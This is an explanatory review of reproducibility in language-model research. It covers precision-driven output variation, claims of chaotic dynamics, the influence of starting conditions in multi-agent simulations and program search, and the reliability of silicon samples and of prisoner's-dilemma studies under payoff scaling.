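Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy, because a different reply isn't necessarily a worse one. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The prompts and the greedy decoding stayed the same. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems). The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models.

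| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest variation, given as "up to 9%" in the paper's summary, is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst settings must be wider. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the model must have solved at least six more problems in the best setting than in the worst. Researchers comparing models on different machines could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in ability.

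The small number of problems is part of the reason. If every answer were a coin toss, the score's standard deviation would be 9.1 points on 30 problems but only 2.2 on 500. The first DeepSeek model's AIME scores therefore varied about as much as chance alone could make them vary, although an estimate from 12 settings is rough. The ordinary models look steadier, perhaps partly because they solve few AIME problems under any setting.

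On MATH500, more than 90% of that DeepSeek model's replies split somewhere in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about a point. Most of the splits either didn't change whether the final answer was correct or were offset by opposite changes on other questions. Accuracy can stay steady while the text changes a lot, as it can when researchers change the wording. Reply length also varied on AIME, where the standard deviation for a single problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. That makes it hard to measure whether a new method shortens a model's reasoning.

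In FP32, only 2.2% of the replies on MATH500 split. FP16, a 16-bit format more precise than BF16, was a less reliable remedy. It reduced the standard deviation on AIME from 9.15 to 5.74 for one DeepSeek model but raised it from 4.60 to 6.00 for the other. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the same model on the same hardware gave different replies in BF16 and FP16 for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test.

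Rounding matters less when researchers sample many answers and average the results. At a temperature of 0.7, the first DeepSeek model's average accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation across six settings of 1.7 points when each average covered 16 runs, and 0.4 points when it covered 64. Ordinary sampling noise probably accounts for much of this variation, although Yuan and colleagues attribute most of it to limited precision. In FP32, where rounding had almost no effect, the standard deviations were still 1.2 and 0.7 points.

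### What it costs to remove the variation

Computing in a fixed order takes longer. In a test on one GPU, Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-8B write 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first version with a fixed order took 55, and an improved version took 42. The company had made little effort to optimise the fixed-order software, so the delay could shrink. Even a fixed order guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software, since a different GPU may add the numbers in a different order.

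Higher precision also helps across different machines, because it makes the rounding errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues report that a model needs twice as much memory and time in FP32 as in BF16, so they built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of replies split, and the model needed 34% less memory than when using FP32 throughout.

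Neither remedy removes the near-ties. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tries to remove them with further training that widens the gap between the top two scores. This could protect against small changes in wording as well as rounding. The risk is that when several answers are equally good, the model will favour one of them even more strongly, which instruction-tuned models already do too much.

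Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that identical output shouldn't be the default goal. A model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and a single greedy reply hides the rest, including rare but dangerous ones. The researchers would prefer that the distribution of replies stay the same between runs, as well as the meaning and safety of what the model writes.

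This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy reply, but a weaker one against fixing the order of addition. Fixing the order doesn't require temperature zero. A researcher can still draw a thousand varied replies and reproduce them later by starting the random number generator from the same state. Rounding is also a poor source of variety, because it changes only choices that were nearly tied and doesn't make a rare dangerous reply easier to find.

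### Is this chaos?

Some researchers describe this sensitivity as chaos. In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but tiny differences between its starting states grow exponentially. If two states begin a distance d(0) apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. With λ = 0.1, a difference of one millionth grows to 1 in about 140 steps. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays this by only 69 steps, which is why more accurate measurements can't extend a weather forecast indefinitely.

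To apply this to a language model, we have to decide what counts as a step. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, treated each layer as a step. They defined a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for how information changes across the layers of a 40-layer model, and concluded that language models are chaotic systems. But the computation for each token passes through every layer only once, and each layer has its own weights, so growth over 40 layers doesn't show whether differences keep growing over a thousand tokens.

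Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed the differences from token to token in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They added a tiny random disturbance to the numbers that represent the prompt's words, without changing the words themselves, then compared the resulting states as the model wrote.

In about 90% of the pairs, both runs produced the same tokens at first. While they matched, the distance between their states often shrank, which gives a negative exponent. Then the runs produced different tokens, and the distance jumped. The exponent was positive for a short time, until the two replies were about as far apart as they could get. An exponential curve generally fitted these measurements poorly.

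Another test showed how the disturbance survived while the runs were still producing the same tokens. Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the runs never split, because the model couldn't attend to the disturbed prompt. With very small windows, they split almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed together, because the disturbed prompt left the window before it had changed a token. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs eventually split. Attention to the earlier text must therefore carry the disturbance forward.

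These results fit the near-tie explanation at least as well as they fit chaos. Each time both runs choose the same token, they add identical text to their input, so the difference between their scores does not change the text. If a reply has a fixed length and no exact ties, a small enough disturbance will leave every token unchanged. Once the runs choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so the distance between them no longer measures how a small disturbance grows.

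Jaca and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that working in separate tokens "prevents a robust global estimate of the maximal Lyapunov exponent". They still see signs of chaos, partly because the model's states form patterns like those of known chaotic systems. Their evidence on whole replies comes from one small model, though they repeated the analysis of individual layers on a second one.

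In the November review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) leaves open whether nearby replies separate at a steady exponential rate. Farid cites Jaca and colleagues for measurements of the separation itself, but writes that the exponent for generation, which would describe that rate, "has not been measured for language models" and lists it among the open problems. Farid adds that the usual theory is hard to apply because the text grows with every token and the model never returns to an earlier state.

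The strongest evidence for chaos that Farid describes comes from work by Jones on an altered form of generation. At each step, the model feeds back an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. This version can have positive exponents and become chaotic under some settings. This suggests that a model's calculations can amplify small differences when it doesn't have to choose a token, but ordinary generation requires that choice at every step.

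Ordinary generation can also become less sensitive as it continues. Older models such as GPT-2 often get stuck repeating a phrase, and Farid measured the repeated tokens' lead over competing tokens. At the weakest point in each repetition, the lead typically grew to about 4.2, or odds of 67 to 1, within three or four cycles. That is far too large for a rounding error like the one between "know" and "have" to overturn.

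A reliable exponent would predict how much extra precision can help. Neighbouring numbers are 65,536 times closer together in FP32 than in BF16. If differences grew exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, the extra precision would delay a split by only ln(65,536)/0.1, or about 110 tokens, and replies thousands of tokens long would still nearly always split. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, only 2.2% did. This rough argument counts against steady exponential growth at anything like that rate. Near-ties explain the result more simply, since few leads are small enough for an FP32 rounding error to reverse.

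## Do starting points decide where a longer run ends?

One different token can change the rest of a reply, and an early difference can also change a longer run, in which a model takes many turns or many copies of a model respond to one another. The first move, opinion or draft becomes part of the input for the next step, so it may affect everything that follows, though its effect may also fade.

Take two runs that start at 48 and 52 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ends depend on what each step does to the difference between them:

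| Rule at each step | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the distance from 50 | 49 and 51 | 49.75 and 50.25 | 49.94 and 50.06 |
| Stay put | 48 and 52 | 48 and 52 | 48 and 52 |
| Double the distance from 50 | 46 and 54 | 34 and 66 | 0 and 100 |

If each step halves the gap between runs with different starting points, the effect of the start fades. If the answers don't change from step to step, the effect persists, and if each step doubles the gap, the effect grows until the answers reach the ends of the scale. Researchers can't tell which is happening from a single run. They need at least two starting points and several runs from each, because sampling alone makes runs differ. They also need enough steps, because half the gap remains after one halving, so the effect of the start can seem to persist in a short run even when it is fading.

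### Sixteen searchers with the same first guess

The grid search by He and colleagues follows a 2012 experiment on people by Mason and Watts. It used copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and nearly every copy began at the exact centre of the grid. The goal for each of the sixteen copies was to maximise its own total score over the fifteen rounds, and a single best point on the 101 by 101 grid scored 100. The researchers ran 480 games with the default prompt, using eight networks and twenty landscapes at each of three levels of difficulty.

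Each copy sees its own results and its three neighbours', so when all four start at (50, 50), it learns one payoff instead of four. The second-round prompts then differ only in the copies' identification numbers, so little except random sampling can lead the copies to different points. The groups spent the first several rounds spreading out, when they could have been using one another's discoveries.

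The copies may share a starting point because it is another of the model's favourite numbers, or because the model didn't consider where the other copies would begin. He and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. Adding an instruction to start at a random point helped even though models are bad at choosing randomly, because the first guesses only had to differ from each other. The ranges in the table cover the three levels of difficulty. The last column shows two conventional programs that build a statistical map of the payoffs and pick the most promising point.

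| | Default start | Random start | Conventional programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff in the last round | 84–91 | 93–97 | 97–100 |
| Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% |

The random start had an average advantage of 9.44 points over the whole game. The advantage was still 6.53 points in the last round, so the groups that began in the centre had only partly caught up.

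The shape of the network mattered much less. The average path between two copies ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 steps across the eight networks, but this whole range changed payoffs by under 3 points, less than a third of the effect of the added sentence. Shorter paths significantly raised payoffs after a random start but not after the default one, possibly because copies that are all at the same point have nothing new to pass on. Someone who had used only the default prompt would have concluded that the network made no difference. However, the gap between the two estimates (1.37 and 0.41 points per extra step) is small enough that it could be chance, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that the random start made the network matter.

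The copies moved back together in later rounds. After a random start, 86% of choices fell within three units of a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for people in the original experiment. By the last round, the copies were 2 to 3 units apart on average, while the people were about 10 units apart. How often a copy followed its neighbours was only weakly related to how well it did, so a group could easily settle around a mediocre point. These results come from one model and one prompt template, and other models may not tend to start in the centre.

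### How early recommendations snowball

Runs can also begin in the same state and end with very different results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the adaptation, each agent's prompt gave it an invented age, country and taste in music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

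For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds":

- one world of 1,440 agents who knew nothing about earlier choices
- eight worlds of 720 agents who saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order
- eight worlds of 720 agents who saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top

Every song's recommendation count began at zero. Agents saw the counts both when picking which songs to read and when judging the lyrics, and they could recommend only the songs they had picked. Each recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw, so a song that a few early agents happened to like could stay ahead of one that most agents would have liked more.

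Songs ended with different shares of the recommendations across the eight worlds. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share between every pair of worlds. When agents couldn't see the counts, two random halves of the same group gave almost identical shares. When agents could see them, the shares differed significantly more in all 13 models. The differences were about twice as large in ordinary models as in reasoning models.

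The next table shows how well two measures predicted a song's success when songs were listed by popularity. The first column is the correlation between a song's share among the first 30 agents and its share among all later agents in that world. The second is the correlation between its share in that world and its share when no agents saw the counts.

| | First 30 agents | Appeal without counts |
|---|---|---|
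| People (Music Lab) | 0.723 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5 | 0.889 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.858 | 0.779 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.986 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.118 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking for the other 690, and a song's own appeal hardly mattered. The effect looks much weaker with GPT-5. Its two correlations are close, so the model would probably have recommended many of the early successes anyway.

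Human groups partly recovered from these accidents. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, the second half of the choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half. When the list was in order of popularity, the models' match with independent appeal changed by about zero on average between the two halves. The models amplified early differences and kept them for 720 agents, though the differences might have shrunk in a longer run.

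The comparison with people is loose because people listened to real music and chose how many songs to try. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models did the same task. More capable models strayed less from their independent choices (rank correlation −0.85 with a general index of ability when the list was sorted by popularity). Letting agents read twelve songs instead of four also weakened the effect without removing it.

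A high count is evidence that a song is good if earlier agents judged the songs for themselves, so following it can be reasonable. But it stops being evidence if those agents were also following the count, and an agent that sees only the total can't tell whether they were.

### Opinions that nobody held at the start

In the classic mathematical model of group opinion, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, everyone repeatedly moves to a weighted average of the opinions around them. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it. Under DeGroot's model, a group whose members start out between 40% and 60% sure of something must therefore stay in that range, but groups of language models often move outside it.

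In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and then exchange answers for five rounds. They ran each of ten cases three times on each of three models. At least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting value in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. The difference between models depends on this threshold, since about three quarters of the runs on every model went more than 2 points beyond the starting range.

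Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden "anchor", an opinion that keeps pulling on a copy whatever the others write. For a copy with opinion x and one neighbour, the rule is

new opinion = x + α(neighbour − x) + β(anchor − x)

where α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. If all three copies start at 0.60, the neighbour term is zero. With an anchor at 0.95 and β at 0.34, about the average in their estimates, each copy moves to 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35 = 0.72. After five rounds they reach 0.91, although nobody started above 0.60. Each round removes about a third of the remaining distance to the anchor, so this group is forgetting its start.

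To test the idea, Pokharel and Dantu fitted the rule to two runs of a case and predicted the third. For Llama, the rule explained 44% of the variance in the changes between rounds, compared with about 5% for the averaging rules. It did no better than averaging for Qwen and far worse for gpt-oss, so almost all the evidence for an anchor comes from Llama.

Agreement between copies of one model that read the same symptoms should add little to their confidence, because the copies aren't independent. Two doctors who reached the same diagnosis independently would have good reason to become more confident. The Llama groups also ended with the right diagnosis less often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for the other two models.

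On matters of opinion, the direction in which groups drift depends on the topic. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) describes 150 simulated discussions of bitcoin and veganism that began with a large majority for or against. Groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval. If every bitcoin group had started with a majority against, opinions would have barely moved, and a researcher might have concluded that groups keep their starting views.

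Other work supports this. The usual terms in the standard equations can't capture a bias that is independent of the agents' initial opinions, so *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a term for it. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) points out that in studies of persuasion, a group may move to one side because the model already leaned that way, not because the arguments were good.

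A small but constant bias can decide which answer a group becomes certain of, while the starting point affects only how long that takes. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) works out the case where every exchange raises the group's average confidence by the same amount, b. After T exchanges, the average is the starting value plus T × b, up to a maximum of 1. If b is 0.01, a group that starts at 0.2 reaches the maximum in 80 exchanges, and one that starts at 0.6 reaches it in 40.

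Real drift may not be constant, so Dhayalkar measured how eight small open models changed their confidence in 73,080 exchanges and used the results to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. Groups based on four of the models became confident of false claims, and the shape of the network explained almost none of the variation in outcomes. But the simulated agents followed rules fitted to those measurements, and small errors in a rule can accumulate over many exchanges just as real drift does.

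Initial opinions may last longer when the model has no view of its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five copies of a model discuss a made-up question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. The copies began with different stances, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and each copy's first opinion stayed in its prompt. In the rule they fitted to describe how opinions changed, the weight on the first opinion ranged from 2% for Mistral Large to 18% for GPT-4o mini. If a copy otherwise adopts the group's average, a weight of 18% leaves it 18% as far from that average as its first opinion was.

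He, Zhang and colleagues also mixed five different models in one discussion, where DeepSeek V3 started strongly positive and Llama 3.3 strongly negative. Llama seemed to hold its position more than DeepSeek did, but either the model or its starting stance could explain this. They warn that other starting stances might give a different pattern.

The starting conditions of a simulated society also include who belongs to it and what they know. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that these can dominate the results without anyone noticing. For example, putting the announcement of a new tax in every agent's prompt builds in the assumption that everyone hears about it on the first day.

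*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 simulated social experiments with five different samples of invented participants and found no significant difference between the samples. This offers only limited reassurance, because the test checked whether some samples gave better results on average across all the experiments, which there was little reason to expect. It would have missed a sample that changed one experiment's result in one direction and another's in the opposite direction.

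### Starting programs and starting prompts

Researchers also use models to search for better programs. The model rewrites a program, a computer scores the new version, and the system builds on the best versions so far. According to *TurboEvolve* (2026), existing systems typically start from a single program, a generic pool or whatever the user adds by hand.

In one test, *HarnessTTT* (2026) ran the same search on a mathematical problem from two different starting programs. Over 15 rounds, one run rose from 0.896 to 0.922 and the other from 0.909 to 0.930, so the gap shrank from 0.013 to 0.008. The run with the weaker start passed 0.909 by the third round, which means the better program gave a head start of about three rounds. There was only one run from each program, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

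Runs from the same starting point can also end with different results. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) started a search system called OpenEvolve from a strong human-designed program. OpenEvolve's average score was 0.689 with one prompt and 0.712 with another. A second system, Engram, did well from the same program with both prompts.

Some methods of searching for better prompts depend more on the first draft than others. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compared three methods of improving an instruction. COPRO gave better results when the first instruction was more detailed, while SIMBA did best with a concise one, perhaps because it adds rules to the original text and a long original leaves less room for useful additions. SIMBA was also the least affected when the researchers reworded the first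 instruction without changing its meaning.

Scoring discards most of what a model writes, which hides the model's own tendencies. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed scoring and had models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the rewrites returned to a structure that had already appeared, so each of those chains produced at most about 20 new structures in 300 steps. A conventional method that replaces random parts of the program didn't get stuck this way.

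A chain that goes round in circles may still depend on its starting point, since it could be circling near its own first program. A study by Hintze and colleagues, which Gurkan and colleagues cite, gives better evidence that runs lose their starting content. In 700 runs, AI systems repeatedly turned a text into an image and the image back into text, and the runs converged on 12 visual themes. Most of the original content was lost, although the starting point may still have influenced which theme a run reached.

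If a run's starting point still affects where it ends, a researcher with a fixed budget may do better with many short runs than with one long one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *Evolution or Illusion?*, using three search methods on five tasks. The best balance between the number of runs and their length depended on the method, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

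Such a reversal is easy to produce. If one method always scores 70 and another scores 90 one time in ten and 60 otherwise, the second averages 63 on a single run and looks worse. With forty runs, it has a 98.5% chance of scoring 90 at least once, and in a search for a good program only the best result counts. Comparing one run of each method would therefore favor the wrong one for anybody who can run forty.

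## Can studies that use models as stand-ins for people or as annotators be trusted?

Two kinds of research use a language model's answers as data. In one, a model answers surveys or plays games in place of people, and its answers form a silicon sample. In the other, a model labels thousands of texts, as research assistants used to do, and the researcher uses the labels in a statistical test. Either way, the researcher has to choose a configuration, meaning the model, the prompt, the temperature and the way of reading the answers. Hundreds of configurations may be equally defensible, and they can give very different results. Without human data to check against, a researcher has little way of knowing which results to believe.

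### How one question gets many answers

Experimental psychologists had a similar problem with human data. A researcher can keep or drop unusual participants, analyse everyone or only the women, and control for age or not. If there is no real effect, one test at the usual 5% threshold has a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive, but twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Someone who reports only the test that gave a significant result can find support for almost any claim. Honest researchers can do this too, because an analysis may seem more sensible once it has worked.

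Language models add to this freedom. Surveying another thousand people is expensive, but another silicon sample or set of labels costs little, so a researcher can try dozens and keep one. The choice also comes earlier than in selective analysis, because a new prompt changes the data themselves. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Model Hacking* that this risk adds to the risk of selective analysis, because the researcher still has to analyse the model's output.

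### 252 silicon samples of the same 85 people

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much the results can vary. The human data came from 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires. One has six questions about whether people generally get what they deserve. In the other, people rate their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

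Cummins had nine models answer as each of the 85 people, varying the temperature or amount of reasoning, how much information about the person the prompt included, and whether the questions came all at once, one questionnaire at a time or one by one. This made 252 configurations and 21,420 simulated participants.

The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.26 among the real participants, but it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the silicon samples. A researcher could therefore find a strong link, no link or a link in the opposite direction, depending on the configuration. With one set-up of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature zero, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. The average over all configurations was 0.21, close to the human figure, but a study that uses only one configuration could get a very different result.

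Some of this spread is due to chance. A correlation based on 85 participants has a standard error of about 0.11, so the differences between the four GPT-3.5 results are less striking than they look. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole range, because the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37 across the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero, where sampling adds almost no noise.

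The human correlation is also uncertain, so it is hard to say which configurations are good. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two random halves and used one half's correlation to predict the other's. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 when Cummins used the silicon samples to make the prediction. A typical silicon sample therefore predicted the correlation almost as well as 42 more people would, but only because a human sample that small predicts it poorly.

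The configuration that did best in this test beat the human half in 89% of splits. It used a small GPT-5 model, gave it no information about the people, and had it answer the two questionnaires in separate requests. Because nothing connected the two sets of answers, any correlation between them was presumably accidental. Ranking first on this benchmark is therefore not enough to distinguish a good simulation from a lucky one.

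The silicon samples did worse at reproducing differences between individuals. The correlation between real and simulated scores never rose above 0.40 on the first questionnaire or 0.22 on the second. A third of the configurations included no information about the person, so they could match people's ranks only by chance, but even detailed descriptions didn't help much.

Configurations that did well on one measure did not necessarily do well on another. Those that ranked people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires. How well a configuration reproduced the spread of answers to one questionnaire was not clearly related to how well it did so for the other.

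The configuration that best matches some human data may not match new people. Cummins chose the configuration that best matched half of the participants. In that half, it gave a correlation of 0.169, where the human figure was 0.165. In the other half, it gave −0.02, where the human figure was 0.357.

### A published result under 66 alternatives

Cummins's second test used a well-known success for silicon samples, a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. They had GPT-3 predict how people in a 2016 American election survey answered one question, given their answers to the others. The questions covered topics such as age, church attendance, party and vote. They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, in the real data and in the predictions. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.72.

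Cummins repeated the task for 500 of the people using 66 configurations, which combined four newer models with different temperatures, prompt styles and amounts of information. In 13 configurations, the models refused to guess details such as race or gender so often that Cummins couldn't do the full analysis. In the other 53, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Depending on the configuration they chose, some researchers would have concluded that silicon samples reproduce the structure of public opinion well, and others that they hardly do.

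The top of that range is less reliable than the bottom because some configurations left very few people with a full set of answers. Among configurations with at least 100 such people, the highest correlation was 0.78. Dropping age, gender and race brought back all 66 configurations, but the range became even wider, from 0.01 to 0.86.

The best choice also depends on how a researcher scores the match. The original study's configuration had an average error of 0.05 in the strength of each link, while the alternatives' errors ran from 0.08 to 0.19, even though some of them had a higher correlation.

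The first test would not have identified the best configuration for the election survey either. That was GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information and a temperature of 1.5, which did better than only about 27% of configurations on the link between the two questionnaires. Choosing a configuration on one half of the people worked much better for the election survey than for the questionnaires, as the correlation fell only from 0.877 to 0.804 in the other half. The larger human sample is probably part of the reason.

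### Why simulated experiments can still predict real ones

Strong evidence also supports silicon samples. Cummins reports that Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments, each run on a nationally representative sample. Such experiments might show people different messages and compare their opinions afterwards. Across 476 effects, the simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.85, and GPT-4 predicted the results at least as well as human forecasters.

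This is consistent with the questionnaire results because the tasks differ. The effect of a message is the difference between two groups. If a model makes everyone one point too favourable, the error appears in both groups and cancels out. The error remains when a researcher wants to know how favourable people are, or which people are more favourable than others.

A correlation across hundreds of effects is also weak evidence about any one of them. A correlation of 0.85 leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, so even after the best possible rescaling, the typical error of a single prediction is about half the typical spread of the real effects (the square root of 0.28 is 0.53). If real effects usually differ from their average by four points, a prediction will usually be off by about two. That is accurate enough to pick the most promising of fifty messages, but not to show that a particular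 message with a one-point effect works.

Rescaling matters because a model could double every effect without changing the correlation with real results. Hewitt and colleagues found that the simulations exaggerated effects and needed adjusting downwards, which they could discover only by comparing the simulations with real experiments.

So a silicon sample can help researchers choose which experiments to run on people. The case for using one instead of people is much weaker, especially for hard-to-reach groups, because researchers have the least human data on those groups and so are least likely to notice that a configuration has failed.

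### Multiplying every payoff in a game

Researchers also have models play games, usually to measure how cooperative they are. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test. The table shows the version used in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). The numbers are penalties, so lower is better.

| Your penalty | The other player chooses A | The other player chooses B |
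|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 6 | 0 |
| You choose B | 10 | 2 |

Choosing A is better for you whatever the other player does. But if both players choose A, each gets 6, and if both choose B, each gets only 2. B is therefore the cooperative choice.

Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is better. If you think the other player will choose B with probability p, choosing B yourself raises your expected penalty by 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p, which is always positive. If all the penalties are λ times as large, the increase is λ(4 − 2p), which is also positive. A player who cares only about the penalties should therefore make the same choices whether they are 0.06 and 0.1 or 6,000 and 10,000. This makes the test less open than most rewordings to the objection that the meaning has changed.

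Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games, each with ten rounds between two copies of the same model. They used ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 and prompts in five languages. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten multipliers.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
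| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Some gap between the highest and lowest of ten values would appear by chance. To check whether chance could explain the gaps they found, Han and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times. The shuffled data almost never produced gaps as large as the real ones, even for Claude.

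Changing the size of the penalties moved the models in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Averaged over the five models, the lowest and highest cooperation rates differed by only 15.4 points, because opposite movements partly cancelled out. Most of the change came at or below the ordinary scale, and there was no consistent pattern above it.

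Each player's prompt also contained either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and the multiplier changed the effect of these words. At the ordinary scale and most others, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative. At the two smallest multipliers, where no penalty is above 1, the two models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish at every scale.

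This odd result may come from the prompt's story about a criminal interrogation, in which a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. But that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed at small penalties. If the instruction dominated when penalties were tiny, a cooperative persona should raise cooperation most at those penalties, so that doesn't explain the reversal either. Models may also process fractions differently from whole numbers, which would fit the scale at which most of the change occurred.

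### A study that found no effect

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues got a different result in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026). They multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10 and found no qualitative change in how five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, behaved. Each prompt gave a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to the model's own, and most of the models defected when it was low and cooperated when it was high.

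Their result is more convincing because they also tested a change that should matter. In the original game, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the other player copies your decision to cooperate with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2b on average, which is better than the 1 point from defecting only when b is above 50%. Multiplying all the points by 3 changes the comparison to 6b against 3, so the threshold stays at 50%. But adding 3 points for anyone whose partner cooperates changes it to 5b against 1, so the threshold falls to 20%. Three of the models did start cooperating at lower percentages when these points were added, so they seemed to follow the structure of the game and ignore the units.

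The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Han and colleagues | Kundu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers besides 1 | 0.01 to 1,000 | 3 and 10 |
| Rounds | 10 | 1 |
| Persona in the prompt | Cooperative or selfish | None |
| Data | 200 games per model and scale | 10 answers per decision |

The most important difference is probably that Kundu and colleagues didn't test small multipliers, which produced most of the change Han and colleagues found. They also collected fewer answers. When a model cooperates half the time, ten answers give a standard error of 16 points, so they could easily have missed a shift as small as Claude's 8 points. They also asked every model to reason before answering, which may have helped the models work out that the units don't matter. The evidence so far suggests that fractions can change a model's play a great deal, while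 moderately larger numbers may have little effect when the prompt gives a clear goal and lets the model reason.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) also reported that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs. It shares many researchers with the 2026 scaling study, but used three multipliers and older models. It describes the numbers as rewards in one place but calls A the defecting choice, which is right only if the numbers are penalties. The 2026 study consistently calls them penalties, but its Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties and then tell the model to maximise its reward, so its comparisons between languages are hard to interpret.

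### When the cooperative choice always has the same letter

In Han and colleagues' experiments, the cooperative choice was always B, so a model that tends to pick the letter B, or the second option, would look cooperative. A constant preference can't explain why cooperation changed with the multiplier. But as in multiple-choice tests, the preference may be stronger when a model has little other basis for choosing, which could be the case with unfamiliar fractions.

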